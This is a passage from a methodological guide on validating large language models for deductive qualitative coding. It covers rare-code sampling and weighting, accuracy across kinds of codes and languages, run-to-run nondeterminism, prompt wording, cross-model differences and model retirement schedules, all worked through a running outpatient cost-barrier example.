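Some studies leave the rarest codes out of the calculation. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* gives kappa only for codes that apply to at least 5 percent of answers, and *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) evaluates at most the four most frequent codes in each dataset, because codes below 1 percent were too rare to assess reliably. This avoids misleading figures, but it leaves the model's accuracy on the rare codes unknown. A team that needs those codes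 for its findings has to collect more examples of them or apply them by hand.

### Oversampling rare codes

Oversampling segments that probably have the code yields more positives with less hand coding. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *The As-If Machine*, a study of whether stories about policy risks change people's attitudes. GPT-4.1 mini coded participants' comments for signs that the person's view was already settled, and found them in about 10 percent of comments. Two people developed the codebook over three rounds of 20 comments and then finalized it. For validation, the researchers drew 100 new comments at random and another 100 based on an earlier prompt's codes, 55 coded as settled and 45 not. The same two people coded all 200 without seeing the model's codes.

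| Kappa | All 200 comments | The 100 random comments |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two people | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Model and coder A | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Model and coder B | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The model seems as good as a person on the full sample and somewhat worse on the random half, but each coder found only 9 to 13 positives in that half, and the intervals for the model's kappas both start at 0.39. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that choosing comments by a model's codes can inflate agreement with the model, so they report both columns. The model also agreed more closely with coder A, who had turned the codebook into the prompt, which is a good reason to have at least one coder who did not write the prompt.

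Oversampling changes the share of positives in the sample, so the team has to weight the segments before drawing conclusions about the full data. Suppose the model codes 728 of 5,200 segments as cost barriers and the other 4,472 as not. The team draws 100 segments from each group. Human coders confirm 57 cost barriers in the first group's sample and find 2 in the second's. Without weights, the model appears to have found 57 of 59 cost barriers, a recall of 0.97.

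But each sampled 1 represents 7.28 segments and each sampled 0 represents 44.72. The 57 confirmed 1s therefore represent about 415 cost barriers, and the 2 cost barriers the model missed represent about 89. Recall is 415 / (415 + 89), or 0.82. Precision is 0.57 with or without weights, because the team sampled at random from all the segments the model coded 1. Tai and Li also reweighted their results to match each category's share of the real data. They had sampled roughly equal numbers of politicians' statements from most categories, although plain description made up 60.5 percent of the real data.

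The weighted recall is still fragile because it depends on two segments. It would have dropped to 0.76 if the human coders had found a third cost barrier among the zeros. This design measures precision well, but the model's misses are hard to find among so many zeros. The team can look for them with a looser screen, such as a prompt to flag any segment where the patient mentions money or work. It then draws most of the sample from the segments that pass the screen and some from the rest, and weights both parts in the same way.

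*The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) describes another way to avoid relying on how one model applies a category. The researchers selected posts for human coding in four rounds, using a different model in each, and mixed random posts with a balanced selection from all categories. The resulting 803 posts still included only a few examples of some categories, and the researchers urge caution about those results. They also used some of the coded posts to extend the codebook and as examples in later prompts. A team that does this should leave those posts out of its validation.

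### When the prompt misses the target

In the original random sample, the outpatient team's model meets the recall target (0.80 against 0.75) but misses the precision target (0.57 against 0.70). The interval for precision runs from 0.39 to 0.73, which includes the target, so the prompt might be good enough, but the team shouldn't assume it is.

The next step is to read the 12 segments that the model wrongly coded 1. Perhaps most of them are complaints about prices from patients who got their care, and the exclusion rule needs to be clearer. Once the team changes the prompt because of these segments, the 200 test segments become part of the development sample, and the next test needs 200 new ones. Each coder will need another three hours and 20 minutes to code those, so the team should first try the revised prompt on all 260 old segments.

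## How accurate the models are, by kind of code

The outpatient team's kappa of 0.62 is an ordinary result. In studies from 2025 and 2026, good models often reach a kappa between 0.6 and 0.9 on codes for things that speakers say openly and the codebook defines clearly. Kappa is often below 0.4 on codes that depend on what a speaker implies or that overlap with other codes. The same model can produce both results with the same codebook, so a team needs to know which of its codes the model is likely to apply inaccurately.

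### What recent studies found

Some of the best results come from *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, which tested 46 model configurations in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the researchers' specifications to write 150 synthetic interview answers in which a refugee describes needs that aid has not met. Each model chose the speaker's main need from nine categories, such as food, income or physical safety. Two people with experience of humanitarian interviews did the same, and a lead researcher settled the 5 percent of cases where they disagreed.

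Agreement with these human codes, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was at least 0.80 for 32 of the 46 configurations. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest agreement at 0.92, close to the 0.94 between the two people. Mistral Large 3 had the lowest at 0.17. Several models improved a lot when they could reason before answering. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, rose from 0.65 to 0.84.

The human coders had also rated how relevant every other category was to each answer, so the study could separate near misses from outright errors. The researchers looked closely at 14 of the reliable models, which chose the same main need as the human coders 82 to 93 percent of the time. Most of their other choices were needs that the speaker had also presented as important, and at most 3.6 percent had nothing to do with the answer. A near miss does little harm if someone will read the passage anyway, but it distorts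 a count of main needs.

Real interviews will probably give lower figures, because the researchers built the answers around a main need and real people don't always have one. The study also comes from KoboToolbox, a data-collection platform that develops its own AI coding functions, although it published the poor results along with the good ones.

Models and people both did much worse on a real focus group. In *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026) used a two-hour discussion in which seven people with long-term health conditions talked about a planned AI tool for physical activity. An expert panel wrote ten codes after reading the transcript and decided which ones applied to each of 124 segments. Two analysts who had not seen the panel's decisions then applied the codes, as did ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and QualiGPT, a set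 of prompts for ChatGPT.

| Average agreement with the panel | Two analysts | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 92.7% | 93.5% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Recall | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| F1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Hill and colleagues conclude that the models were no worse than the analysts, having decided beforehand that this meant an AC1 less than 0.03 below the analysts' average. A script that always answered no would probably have passed that test too. On average, a code applied to only 7.8 percent of the segments, so the script would have agreed with the panel about 92 percent of the time, with an AC1 of about 0.92. The analysts and the models both missed about two thirds of what the panel had coded, and the better of the two analysts had a recall of 0.41, higher than any of the models.

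GPT-4o, an older model, came much closer to its human coders in a study of medical education. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research* (DeRegnaucourt, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), three medical students developed 49 codes from a one-hour focus group in which four other students discussed a tool for practising with simulated patients. GPT-4o then decided whether each code applied to each of the 48 speaking turns, making 2,352 decisions. Kappa averaged 0.71 and was above 0.60 for 33 of the codes. GPT-4o found 94 of the 122 cases where people had applied a code (recall 0.77) and applied codes wrongly 57 times (precision 0.62).

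The average kappa is less reliable than it looks, because each code applied to only two or three turns on average. If a code applies to two turns and the model makes no false positives, kappa is 1.00 when the model finds both, 0.66 when it finds one and 0 when it finds neither. The codebook also came from the same transcript and quoted it, which may have made some decisions easy. DeRegnaucourt and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, since GPT-4o missed some turns whose wording closely matched the codebook.

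### What separates easy codes from hard ones

Models are more accurate on codes for things people tend to say outright. In the humanitarian study, "physical safety" caused a disproportionate number of errors for nearly all of the 14 models, while "medical treatment" did so for only three. People who need medicine usually say so, but they may describe a threat only indirectly, for example by recounting what happened on the way to the latrine. Six of the models also got fewer than 80 percent of the answers about discrimination right. They tended to code the service the speaker had been refused, so they coded a patient being turned away from a clinic because of their identity as "medical treatment". Some of the weaker models also applied a code because of a loosely related word, such as "education" when a speaker merely mentioned children.

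GPT-4o made similar errors on the medical student data. It applied the code "synthesizing information", meant for a skill the students had practised, to a turn in which a student only suggested adding check boxes to the tool. The outpatient team's prompt tries to prevent this confusion of hypothetical and actual events. GPT-4o also applied "excitement" more freely than the human coders had, but when they reread those turns, they found that many did sound excited. Some of the model's apparent errors on codes about tone may therefore be omissions by the human coders. GPT-4o also failed to apply "history taking" to a turn that mentioned it explicitly, in the words "being able to practice that history-taking".

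Models also have trouble with codes whose boundaries depend on why someone said something. In *When LLMs Fall Short in Deductive Coding*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) had several models sort what Chinese medical students said to a simulated patient into 12 codes. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.75 for routine background questions and for small talk, but only 0.15 for questions that test an idea about the cause of the illness, such as "Does the pain get worse when climbing stairs?" Such questions look like ordinary questions about symptoms, and models often coded them that way, though a medical expert can see what the student is trying to find out.

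That code was also rare, and GPT-4o's kappa was 0.35 or lower on seven of the eight rare codes. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because no model got above 0.44 on "judgmental" questions, the most common type in a second dataset of students' questions in English. The models kept confusing them with requests and with questions that ask for confirmation. Li and colleagues also tested small classifiers trained on thousands of hand-coded segments, an option for teams that already have such data. The best classifier reached at least 0.84 on the four frequent codes, well above the language models, but it too scored zero on four of the rare ones.

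A good codebook can reduce the overlap. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how language models behave when a user pushes them, six models coded 198 transcripts, none of which were used as examples in the codebook. Their agreement with the author's codes (kappa) was 0.84 to 0.91 with the full codebook and 0.68 to 0.81 with a simpler set of rules based on markers in the text. Another reader might have coded some transcripts differently from the author, who also wrote the codebook.

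The number of codes matters less than one might expect. In the earlier work reviewed in *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), small sets of codes generally gave high agreement and codebooks with 10 to 30 codes gave very mixed results. But GPT-4o did better with 49 codes than newer models did with the ten codes in the healthcare study. Many of the 49 were narrow, such as the one for a simulated consultation that ended too early, whereas the ten included broad subjects such as trust in the health system. GPT-4o also considered one code at a time, though that doesn't always help. When Li and colleagues asked about their 12 codes separately, kappa for most of the rare ones fell below 0.20, and the models often assigned broader codes that they would not have chosen in a direct comparison.

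#### When the meaning lies outside the segment

In a conversation, the words that justify a code may be several lines away from the turn being coded. One student in the medical focus group described how a simulated consultation broke off when she tried to explain her diagnosis. In her next turn she added, "I was just explaining that he was having a heart attack, right?" The human coders gave both turns the code for a consultation that ended too early, but GPT-4o gave it only to the first, even though its prompt included surrounding turns.

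Liu, Zambrano and colleagues (2025), in *Qualitative Coding with GPT-4*, measured how much context and examples help with different codes. They used three datasets: the tutoring transcripts, pupils' observations in an astronomy game, and changes that beginners made to their computer programs. For the tutoring lines, GPT-4 Turbo received either the code's definition alone, the definition with three explained examples, or both of these plus the three preceding lines and some background. Kappa for six of the ten codes was as follows:

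| Code | Between two people | Definition only | With examples | With examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Greetings | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Session logistics | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Guided practice | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Clarification | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Feedback | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

A definition alone was enough for GPT-4 to code questions and greetings, which are easy to recognise from a single line. Context helped with guided practice, which often continues over several lines. It reduced accuracy for codes that usually need only one line, such as session logistics, because GPT-4 sometimes gave the current line a code that applied to the preceding lines. Examples could also reduce accuracy. After seeing "All right, fellas" as an example of a greeting, GPT-4 coded 23 lines containing "All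 right" as greetings, including "All right, let's look at number one."

In the programming data, two people agreed well on whether a student had changed the body of a function (kappa 0.79), but GPT-4 reached only 0.10. The prompt included only the changed lines, and it is often impossible to tell from these where they belong in the program. GPT-4 reached 0.93 on whether the student had added a new line, which required no other information. A better model would not have helped much with the function bodies, because the prompt left out the necessary information.

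Across the three datasets, codes that were hard for people were mostly hard for GPT-4 too, but the table shows exceptions in both directions. The two people initially agreed poorly on session logistics, yet GPT-4 matched their final codes well when given examples. On clarification, the two people initially agreed well, but GPT-4 matched their final codes poorly. A low kappa between people is therefore a reason to check a code more closely, but it doesn't prove that a model will fail on it.

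#### Predicting accuracy from the codebook

Liu and colleagues asked eleven experienced researchers to rate the ten tutoring codes. When GPT-4 was given only the definition, it tended to do better on codes the researchers rated as clearer (a correlation of 0.50). When it was given examples and context, it tended to do better on codes they rated as more concrete (0.55). With only ten codes, correlations of this size could easily be due to chance, though they fit the rest of the evidence.

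Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, examined how GPT-4o mini's accuracy varied across 20 codes from education, law, sociology and medicine. F1 ranged from 0.31 to 0.89, with an average of 0.68. Accuracy was higher for short segments on one subject and for short definitions with varied wording. It was lower when the codebook and the text differed in how technical their vocabulary was. If patients talk about not being able to pay for tablets, for example, the codebook should use similar words rather than phrases like "financially motivated non-adherence".

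The finding about short definitions is harder to use because difficult codes usually need long ones. Kim and Mitchell tried to account for this by measuring how technical and ambiguous the words were, but simple words can still describe a difficult distinction. The outpatient team should not delete its exclusion rules just to shorten the prompt.

### Languages and groups that models know less well

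Language models learn mostly from text on the internet, which contains far more English than Swahili or Wolof. The effect on coding seems to depend on both the language and the task. The International Food Policy Research Institute tested several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and open models from Mistral, on more than 4,000 answers from a phone survey in Tanzania, in which people described their main job in Swahili. The institute's *AI in qualitative research* reports that the models chose the same occupational category as human coders in roughly 80 to 87 percent of cases. That is a good result for a language with little training text, but occupation is a very concrete kind of code.

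Results for other African languages differ widely. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compares models on seven tasks in 14 languages. On average, every model did better in English than in the African languages. On sorting texts by topic, the task closest to deductive coding, Gemini 2.0 did about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. In a comparison using GPT-4o, results were weakest for languages with little text online, such as Wolof.

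For widely used languages, a team may not need to translate its prompt. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025), a model used the same English prompt to rate psychiatric symptoms from interviews in English, Spanish and Korean. From open interviews, it underestimated the total symptom score by an average of 10.4 points in English, 4.8 in Spanish and 6.9 in Korean. The errors were smaller in Spanish and Korean, so there is no sign that the English prompt increased them. The groups of patients may have differed in other ways, however, so the result doesn't show that the model understood Spanish better. The model was also assigning scores, so the result may not apply to assigning codes.

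A model can also know a language well and still misunderstand a particular group of speakers. *Comparing the Efficacy and Efficiency of Human and Generative AI* (Prescott, Yeager and colleagues, 2024) analysed 40 text messages reminding people with HIV who use methamphetamine to take their medication. "Tina" is slang for the drug, and "fun" and "partying" can refer to using it. ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard took "fun" literally and coded such messages as enjoyment. One of the two human teams recognised the references, but the other apparently missed them too. Coding these messages correctly requires knowledge of the people in the study, which researchers can add to the codebook.

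Some cultural material seems to require more than a list of slang. A scoping review, *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research*, describes a study by Sakaguchi and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 agreed with people more than 80 percent of the time on descriptive themes such as "personal experience", but only about 30 percent of the time on themes that called for cultural and emotional interpretation, such as "fate". *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) reports that models identifying features of rituals in ethnographic texts had an average F1 of only 0.12 to 0.41 against expert codes. Changing the prompt raised F1 by no more than 0.07 for most of the models.

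Checking the codes is also hardest where models are least familiar with the material. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) points out that researchers often turn to language models because good human coding in several languages is hard to get. They then lack the human codes to test the model. A team with interviews in two languages needs a validation sample in each, because good results in the larger group can hide poor ones in the smaller.

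Something similar could happen in the outpatient study even though everyone speaks English. A rural patient might say, "I let my prescriptions sit till the calves sold." Someone who knows farming will understand that the patient had no money until then, but a model might not.

### Why the figures can't be ranked

The scoping review found agreement between models and people ranging from 36 to 99 percent. In the deductive part of the study by Prescott and colleagues, ChatGPT-3.5 agreed with people 37 percent of the time and Bard 36 percent. Two years later, the models in the healthcare study by Hill and colleagues agreed with the panel 93.5 percent of the time. The difference between these two studies does not by itself show that models have improved enormously.

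But the two studies used different measures. Prescott and colleagues appear to have left out messages to which neither side gave a theme, so their percentage is much like Jaccard similarity. The three models in the healthcare study averaged only 0.23 on Jaccard similarity. Nor do the results show that models have got worse, because in the 2024 study the models and the people each drew up their own codebook from theories of health behaviour, and the researchers compared only the themes that both had found. The two human coders agreed on only 31 percent of their decisions before discussing their differences.

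Even the same statistic can mean different things in two studies, because it depends on how common a code is. In the outpatient team's validation sample, the model found 80 percent of the cost barriers and wrongly coded 6.7 percent of the other segments. If those two rates stayed the same, its scores would still change with the prevalence of cost barriers:

| Segments with a cost barrier | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | F1 |
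|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 93% | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 92% | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 87% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The last row resembles what happens when researchers balance their data before testing. Kim and Mitchell balanced theirs, so their average F1 of 0.68 would probably have been lower on data with the natural mix of codes.

The studies also differ in how they set the human reference codes. In the healthcare study, the panel that wrote the codes also decided the right answers, and it may have relied on an understanding of the codes that the analysts and models did not share. In the humanitarian study, the models received the same written definitions as the coders, who had followed them closely enough to agree on almost every answer. Some studies also report the best of several prompts. Liu and colleagues found a kappa of at least 0.70 for 25 of 34 codes, but only by choosing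 the best prompt for each code after seeing the results. A team that had to choose its prompts beforehand would have done less well.

A recent publication date doesn't guarantee a recent model. The medical education study appeared in August 2026 but used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, while the humanitarian study included models released in 2026. Comparisons within one study are much safer, because a difference in scores on the same texts is much more likely to come from the models. Wen, Clough and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging large language models for thematic analysis*, tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on the same texts from a British charity. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.61 to 0.65, and GPT-4o mini did worse.

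Published results are therefore more useful for deciding which codes to check most carefully than for predicting an exact score. If the outpatient team adds a code for being treated unfairly by staff, it should expect more errors than with "cost barrier" and set aside more segments for hand coding.

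## Whether the same text gets the same code again

The outpatient team's recall of 0.80 comes from one run of one prompt on one model. If the team ran the same prompt tomorrow, a few codes would probably change. Rewording the prompt or switching models would change more, and within a year the provider may alter or withdraw the model. These changes have different causes, so the team has to test for them separately.

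### The same prompt, run again

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The software usually draws each token at random from several candidates, favouring the more likely ones, and the temperature setting controls how strongly. At temperature T, the software raises each candidate's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.8 for some segment and "0" a probability of 0.2. At temperature 1, one run in five returns a 0. At temperature 0.5, about one run in 17 does, and at zero the software always takes the more likely token. If the prompt asks for the reason first, the software also draws each word of the reason this way, and one different word early on can lead to a different code.

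Researchers who want repeatable codes often set the temperature to zero and fix the seed, a number that makes the random draws come out the same way each time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes this as a common assumption about how to get identical output. It doesn't work reliably because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the sum. In most programming languages, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's server processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers, an explanation that *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits to the company Thinking Machines Lab. The server may compute the same batch identically every time, but a researcher's request lands in a different batch on each run. When two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last decimal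 place can decide between them, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. A seed can't prevent this because the difference doesn't come from a random draw.

Numerical precision and hardware also affect the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares results across 12 runtime configurations and notes that users often have no control over the hardware. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes server software that makes identical output technically possible by computing the same result whatever the batch. This software runs somewhat slower, and only whoever runs the server can install it. A team with a local model can get much of the same consistency by keeping the machine and software unchanged and sending one segment at a time.

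Researchers can no longer set the temperature on many current commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting unless they have switched off the model's reasoning, which some models don't allow. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature as removed from the API version of October 21, 2026. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) sent a temperature setting to four models on other services, which still accepted it.

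| Model | Can the researcher set the temperature? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning effort set to "none" |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later Claude models | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Only through an API version from before October 21, 2026 |
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.5, DeepSeek v4-pro | Yes, in the tests by Tamme and colleagues |
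| Local models | Yes |

Where the temperature can be set, zero is still the sensible choice for coding, but the team should expect some variation. In *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety*, Alshaikh, Santana and colleagues (2026) had three models sort 116 quotations from online forums on software and project management into seven codes, ten times each at temperature zero. With a prompt without examples, kappa with the human codes ranged across the ten runs from 0.36 to 0.47 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0.36 to 0.43 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 0.29 to 0.35 for DeepSeek-Chat. A researcher who ran Gemini once could have reported any figure in its range. Alshaikh and colleagues call repeated runs a minimum standard.

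Measuring each run's kappa with the human codes can miss some of the instability, because two runs can have the same kappa and still match those codes on different segments. To find out whether a segment keeps its code, the team has to compare the runs with each other.

### Ten ChatGPT conversations as ten coders

*ChatGPT for Automated Qualitative Research* (Bijker, Merkouris and colleagues, 2024) compared runs with each other, using the free version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) in June 2023. ChatGPT first went through forum posts and extracted 585 short descriptions of ways to eat less sugar. It then wrote ten coding schemes based on the Theoretical Domains Framework, a list of 14 influences on behaviour such as knowledge, goals and emotion. The researchers applied each scheme to all 585 descriptions in ten new conversations and treated each conversation as a separate coder.

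The study measured agreement among the ten conversations with Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two coders. The abstract gives a range of 0.58 to 0.73 for the theory-based schemes. In the detailed results, three of the ten schemes fall below that range, the lowest at 0.52. When ChatGPT coded directly into the 14 original domains, with only their names in the prompt, agreement was 0.66. All of these figures compare ChatGPT with itself. People checked only the earlier step, in which ChatGPT extracted the descriptions, so the study doesn't show how many of the codes were right.

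Stability differed much more between codes than between schemes. In one of the two schemes that reached 0.73, "social influences" had a kappa of 0.87, "emotion" 0.35 and "memory, attention, and decision processes" 0.13. Wording seems to explain part of this. One scheme defined "behavioral regulation" abstractly, as monitoring, controlling and modifying behaviour, and the code's kappa was 0.43. Another scheme's definition mentioned portion control, substitution and gradual reduction, and the code's kappa was 0.77. The schemes also differed in their other codes, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that a vague definition makes a code less stable as well as less accurate. The team can therefore reduce variation between runs by improving its codebook, even on a model with no temperature setting.

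The chat window may have added some variation of its own, because the researchers pasted in the descriptions in several lots per conversation.

### A coder can be stable and wrong

In *When Qualitative Research Meets Large Language Model*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested deductive coding with QualiGPT, a tool they had developed and that Hill and colleagues also used. Two research assistants and GPT-4 used a codebook of 54 labels to code 200 messages from a Discord server for developers who build tools for the streaming site Twitch. GPT-4 coded them three times. Fleiss' kappa was 0.87 among GPT-4's three runs, and kappa was 0.73 between the two assistants.

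Fleiss' kappa for the three coders, two people and GPT-4, averaged only about 0.46. This overstates GPT-4's agreement with the people because it includes their agreement with each other, which was 0.73. Fleiss' kappa is roughly the average over all pairs of coders, so GPT-4's kappa with each person must have been about 0.33, since (0.73 + 0.33 + 0.33) / 3 = 0.46.

GPT-4 was therefore more consistent than the people, but it often chose a different code from theirs in every run. The two assistants had helped write the codebook, so some of the disagreement probably comes from rules they never wrote down. In some cases, GPT-4 may have had the better answer. But Zhang and colleagues go too far when they take the 0.87 as a sign that models may come to match or surpass human consistency in coding. Three runs of one model share the same training and prompt, so they repeat the same mistakes.

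In the study by Alshaikh and colleagues, three models repeatedly overapplied the code "sharing negative feedback" to forum quotations. People applied it to 4 of the 116 quotations, while the models applied it to about 19 to 21 without examples in the prompt and to between 13 and 21 with seven examples per code. A model can also be stable because it hardly distinguishes between texts. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Codebook-Guided Coding of Students' Mathematics Metaphor Responses* (2026) describes a model whose codes agreed well across three runs mainly because it gave about 83 percent of the answers a single code.

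This limits what a majority vote can do, because voting makes the model's usual answer more likely to be the final code, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a model gives a segment the right code in 80 percent of runs. The majority of three runs is then right 90 percent of the time, and the majority of five 94 percent. If the model gives another segment the right code in only 30 percent of runs, the majority of three is right 22 percent of the time and the majority of five 16 percent. If the outpatient team's model mistakes docked pay for a scheduling problem, all ten runs will return a zero. Votes are still useful for finding doubtful cases, and Tang and colleagues recommend having a person review decisions where the vote is split.

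### The same instructions in other words

Two researchers who write a prompt from the same codebook entry will choose different words. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, tested how much this matters with 20 differently worded prompts that all asked for the same thing. GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model, both at temperature zero, sorted 500 questions by the kind of answer they called for, such as a number, a place or a person.

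GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 0.55 to 0.81 depending on the prompt, and Llama's from 0.39 to 0.76. GPT-4o mini did best when the prompt told it to examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer expected. It did worst when the prompt began "If someone asks the following question, what kind of answer are they expecting". Both prompts listed the same six categories.

To measure stability without human codes, Liu calculates the pairwise agreement rate, which is the share of texts that get the same code from two prompts:

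PAR = (number of texts with the same code from both prompts) / (number of texts)

The average agreement across all pairs of prompts measures overall stability, and the standard deviation shows whether a few prompts produce codes that differ from the rest. The same formula works for repeated runs or different models.

Both prompts above name the categories without defining them. When a prompt doesn't say what "entity" covers, the rest of its wording has more influence on the codes. A full entry like the one for "cost barrier" should reduce this variation, though Liu did not test this. In a second task, rating how truthful political statements were, the codes varied less with the wording. Liu suggests this is because the task depends on factual knowledge. Part of the difference may also come from the scoring, since the ratings formed a six-step scale and two prompts that produced neighbouring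 ratings still counted as 80 percent in agreement.

Taking the majority code from ten prompts instead of using one reduced the standard deviation by 90 percent and raised accuracy by about 9 percent on the question-sorting task. The 90 percent figure is probably somewhat too high, because two sets of ten drawn from the same 20 prompts share five on average. Ten prompts also cost ten times as much. Most teams would do better to test three or four rewordings and improve the codebook entry if the codes change with the wording.

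### The same codebook on another model

Tamme and colleagues compared eight models on 13,166 units from 668 interviews that an AI interviewer had conducted in one organisation. For each of six themes, every model read the same 15 interviews and wrote a codebook. Each model then coded all the units three times with its own codebook and three times with Claude Opus 4.8's. The researchers measured agreement with a version of Krippendorff's alpha that gives partial credit for overlapping sets of codes.

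| Comparison | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Three runs of one model, own codebook | 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the model |
| Three runs of one model, shared codebook | 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the model |
| Eight models with each other, shared codebook | 0.66 to 0.72, depending on the theme |

The models were about as consistent when using the shared codebook as when using their own, so the lower agreement between models comes mainly from applying the same definitions differently. Alpha may also be somewhat inflated, because two blank answers count as agreement and the models left roughly a quarter to two fifths of the units uncoded when using their own codebooks.

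The choice of model affected the categories even more visibly. GPT-4.1 wrote an average of 15 codes per theme, while DeepSeek v4-pro wrote 25. On workload, Opus 4.8 had separate codes for working hours, the causes of a heavy workload, protected time and recovery, stress, and whether the workload was sustainable overall. GPT-4.1 had three codes, for how heavy the workload was, how people set priorities, and how often they had to switch tasks. A company that wants to know whether its staff get time to recover could count the answers with Opus's codebook, but not with GPT-4.1's. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated 15 of its 16 codes on employee engagement as matters of degree, whereas DeepSeek treated none of its 27 that way.

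Each model wrote only one codebook per theme, so a second attempt by the same model might also have looked different. The study also has no human codes, so it can't show which codebook or model was best. It is still a good reason for people to choose the categories themselves, even if a model drafts the definitions. The outpatient team has done this, so the relevant figure for them is the agreement of about 0.69 between models on a shared codebook. If two models give clearly different shares of cost barriers, the team should rely on the one that is more accurate on human-coded segments. A difference between models could be large enough to reverse a comparison between urban and rural patients.

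### The same prompt, months later

A provider can change a model without changing its name. *OLAF* (2025), a proposed framework for annotation in software engineering research, lists this as a source of variation separate from wording and sampling. The risk is greatest when the model name has no date. Tamme and colleagues requested "gpt-4.1" and recorded receiving the April 14, 2025 version, which they could have requested by its full name.

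A change in the model is hard to measure afterwards. Bijker and colleagues cite an earlier study that had ChatGPT code students' problem-solving chats on two dates and found 90 percent agreement between the two sets of codes. Two runs on the same day might have differed just as much, so that figure doesn't show whether the model had changed. Testing for a change requires several runs on the first date as a baseline.

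Differences between named model versions are easier to show. On the Discord messages, the three-coder kappa was about 0.46 with GPT-4 and 0.38 with its successor, GPT-4o. In the study of mathematics metaphors, GPT-4o mini assigned exactly the same set of codes in two runs for 87 percent of answers, while the newer GPT-5 mini did so for 64 percent. A newer model may be better at most tasks and still match a team's coders less closely or code less consistently, so the team has to validate its prompt again after an upgrade.

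Sooner or later an upgrade becomes unavoidable. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the dates on which their own APIs stop accepting requests for a model. As of early December 2026, the schedules include these:

| Model | Last day or earliest possible last day |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 30, 2026 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3 | December 11, 2026 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 | January 14, 2027 |
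| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 22, 2027 |
| GPT-5.1 | April 1, 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not before May 28, 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not before November 9, 2027 |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model and acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for comparative studies. OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models, although its list shows three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A model can disappear from the chat interface much earlier than from the API. According to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI scheduled the removal of those models from ChatGPT for February 13, 2026, but left them in the API.

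These periods are short compared with the time academic publishing takes. The medical education study by DeRegnaucourt and colleagues appeared in August 2026, and the version of GPT-4o it used leaves the API five months later. A team that expects others to repeat its coding should consider a local model, because it can keep the model file. A team that uses a commercial model should choose a dated version where one exists, code all its data within a few days, and save every answer, because it may not be able to reproduce them.

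### A check for a small team

Before coding new segments for the next validation, the outpatient team can test whether its revised prompt gives the same codes on repeated runs. It can use the 200 segments from the first validation, 20 of which contain a cost barrier.

| What the team runs on the 200 segments | Calls |
|---|---|
| The same prompt five times on one day | 1,000 |
| Three rewordings of the prompt, once each | 600 |
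| The original prompt on another company's model, once | 200 |
| The original prompt again after coding the full data | 200 |

Tamme and colleagues paid about $0.54 to $8.96 to code 1,000 units once, depending on the model. At those prices, 2,000 calls would cost about $1 to $18. The team's cost will differ because it sends a short codebook entry with every segment, whereas Tamme and colleagues sent a long codebook with up to 60 units at a time.

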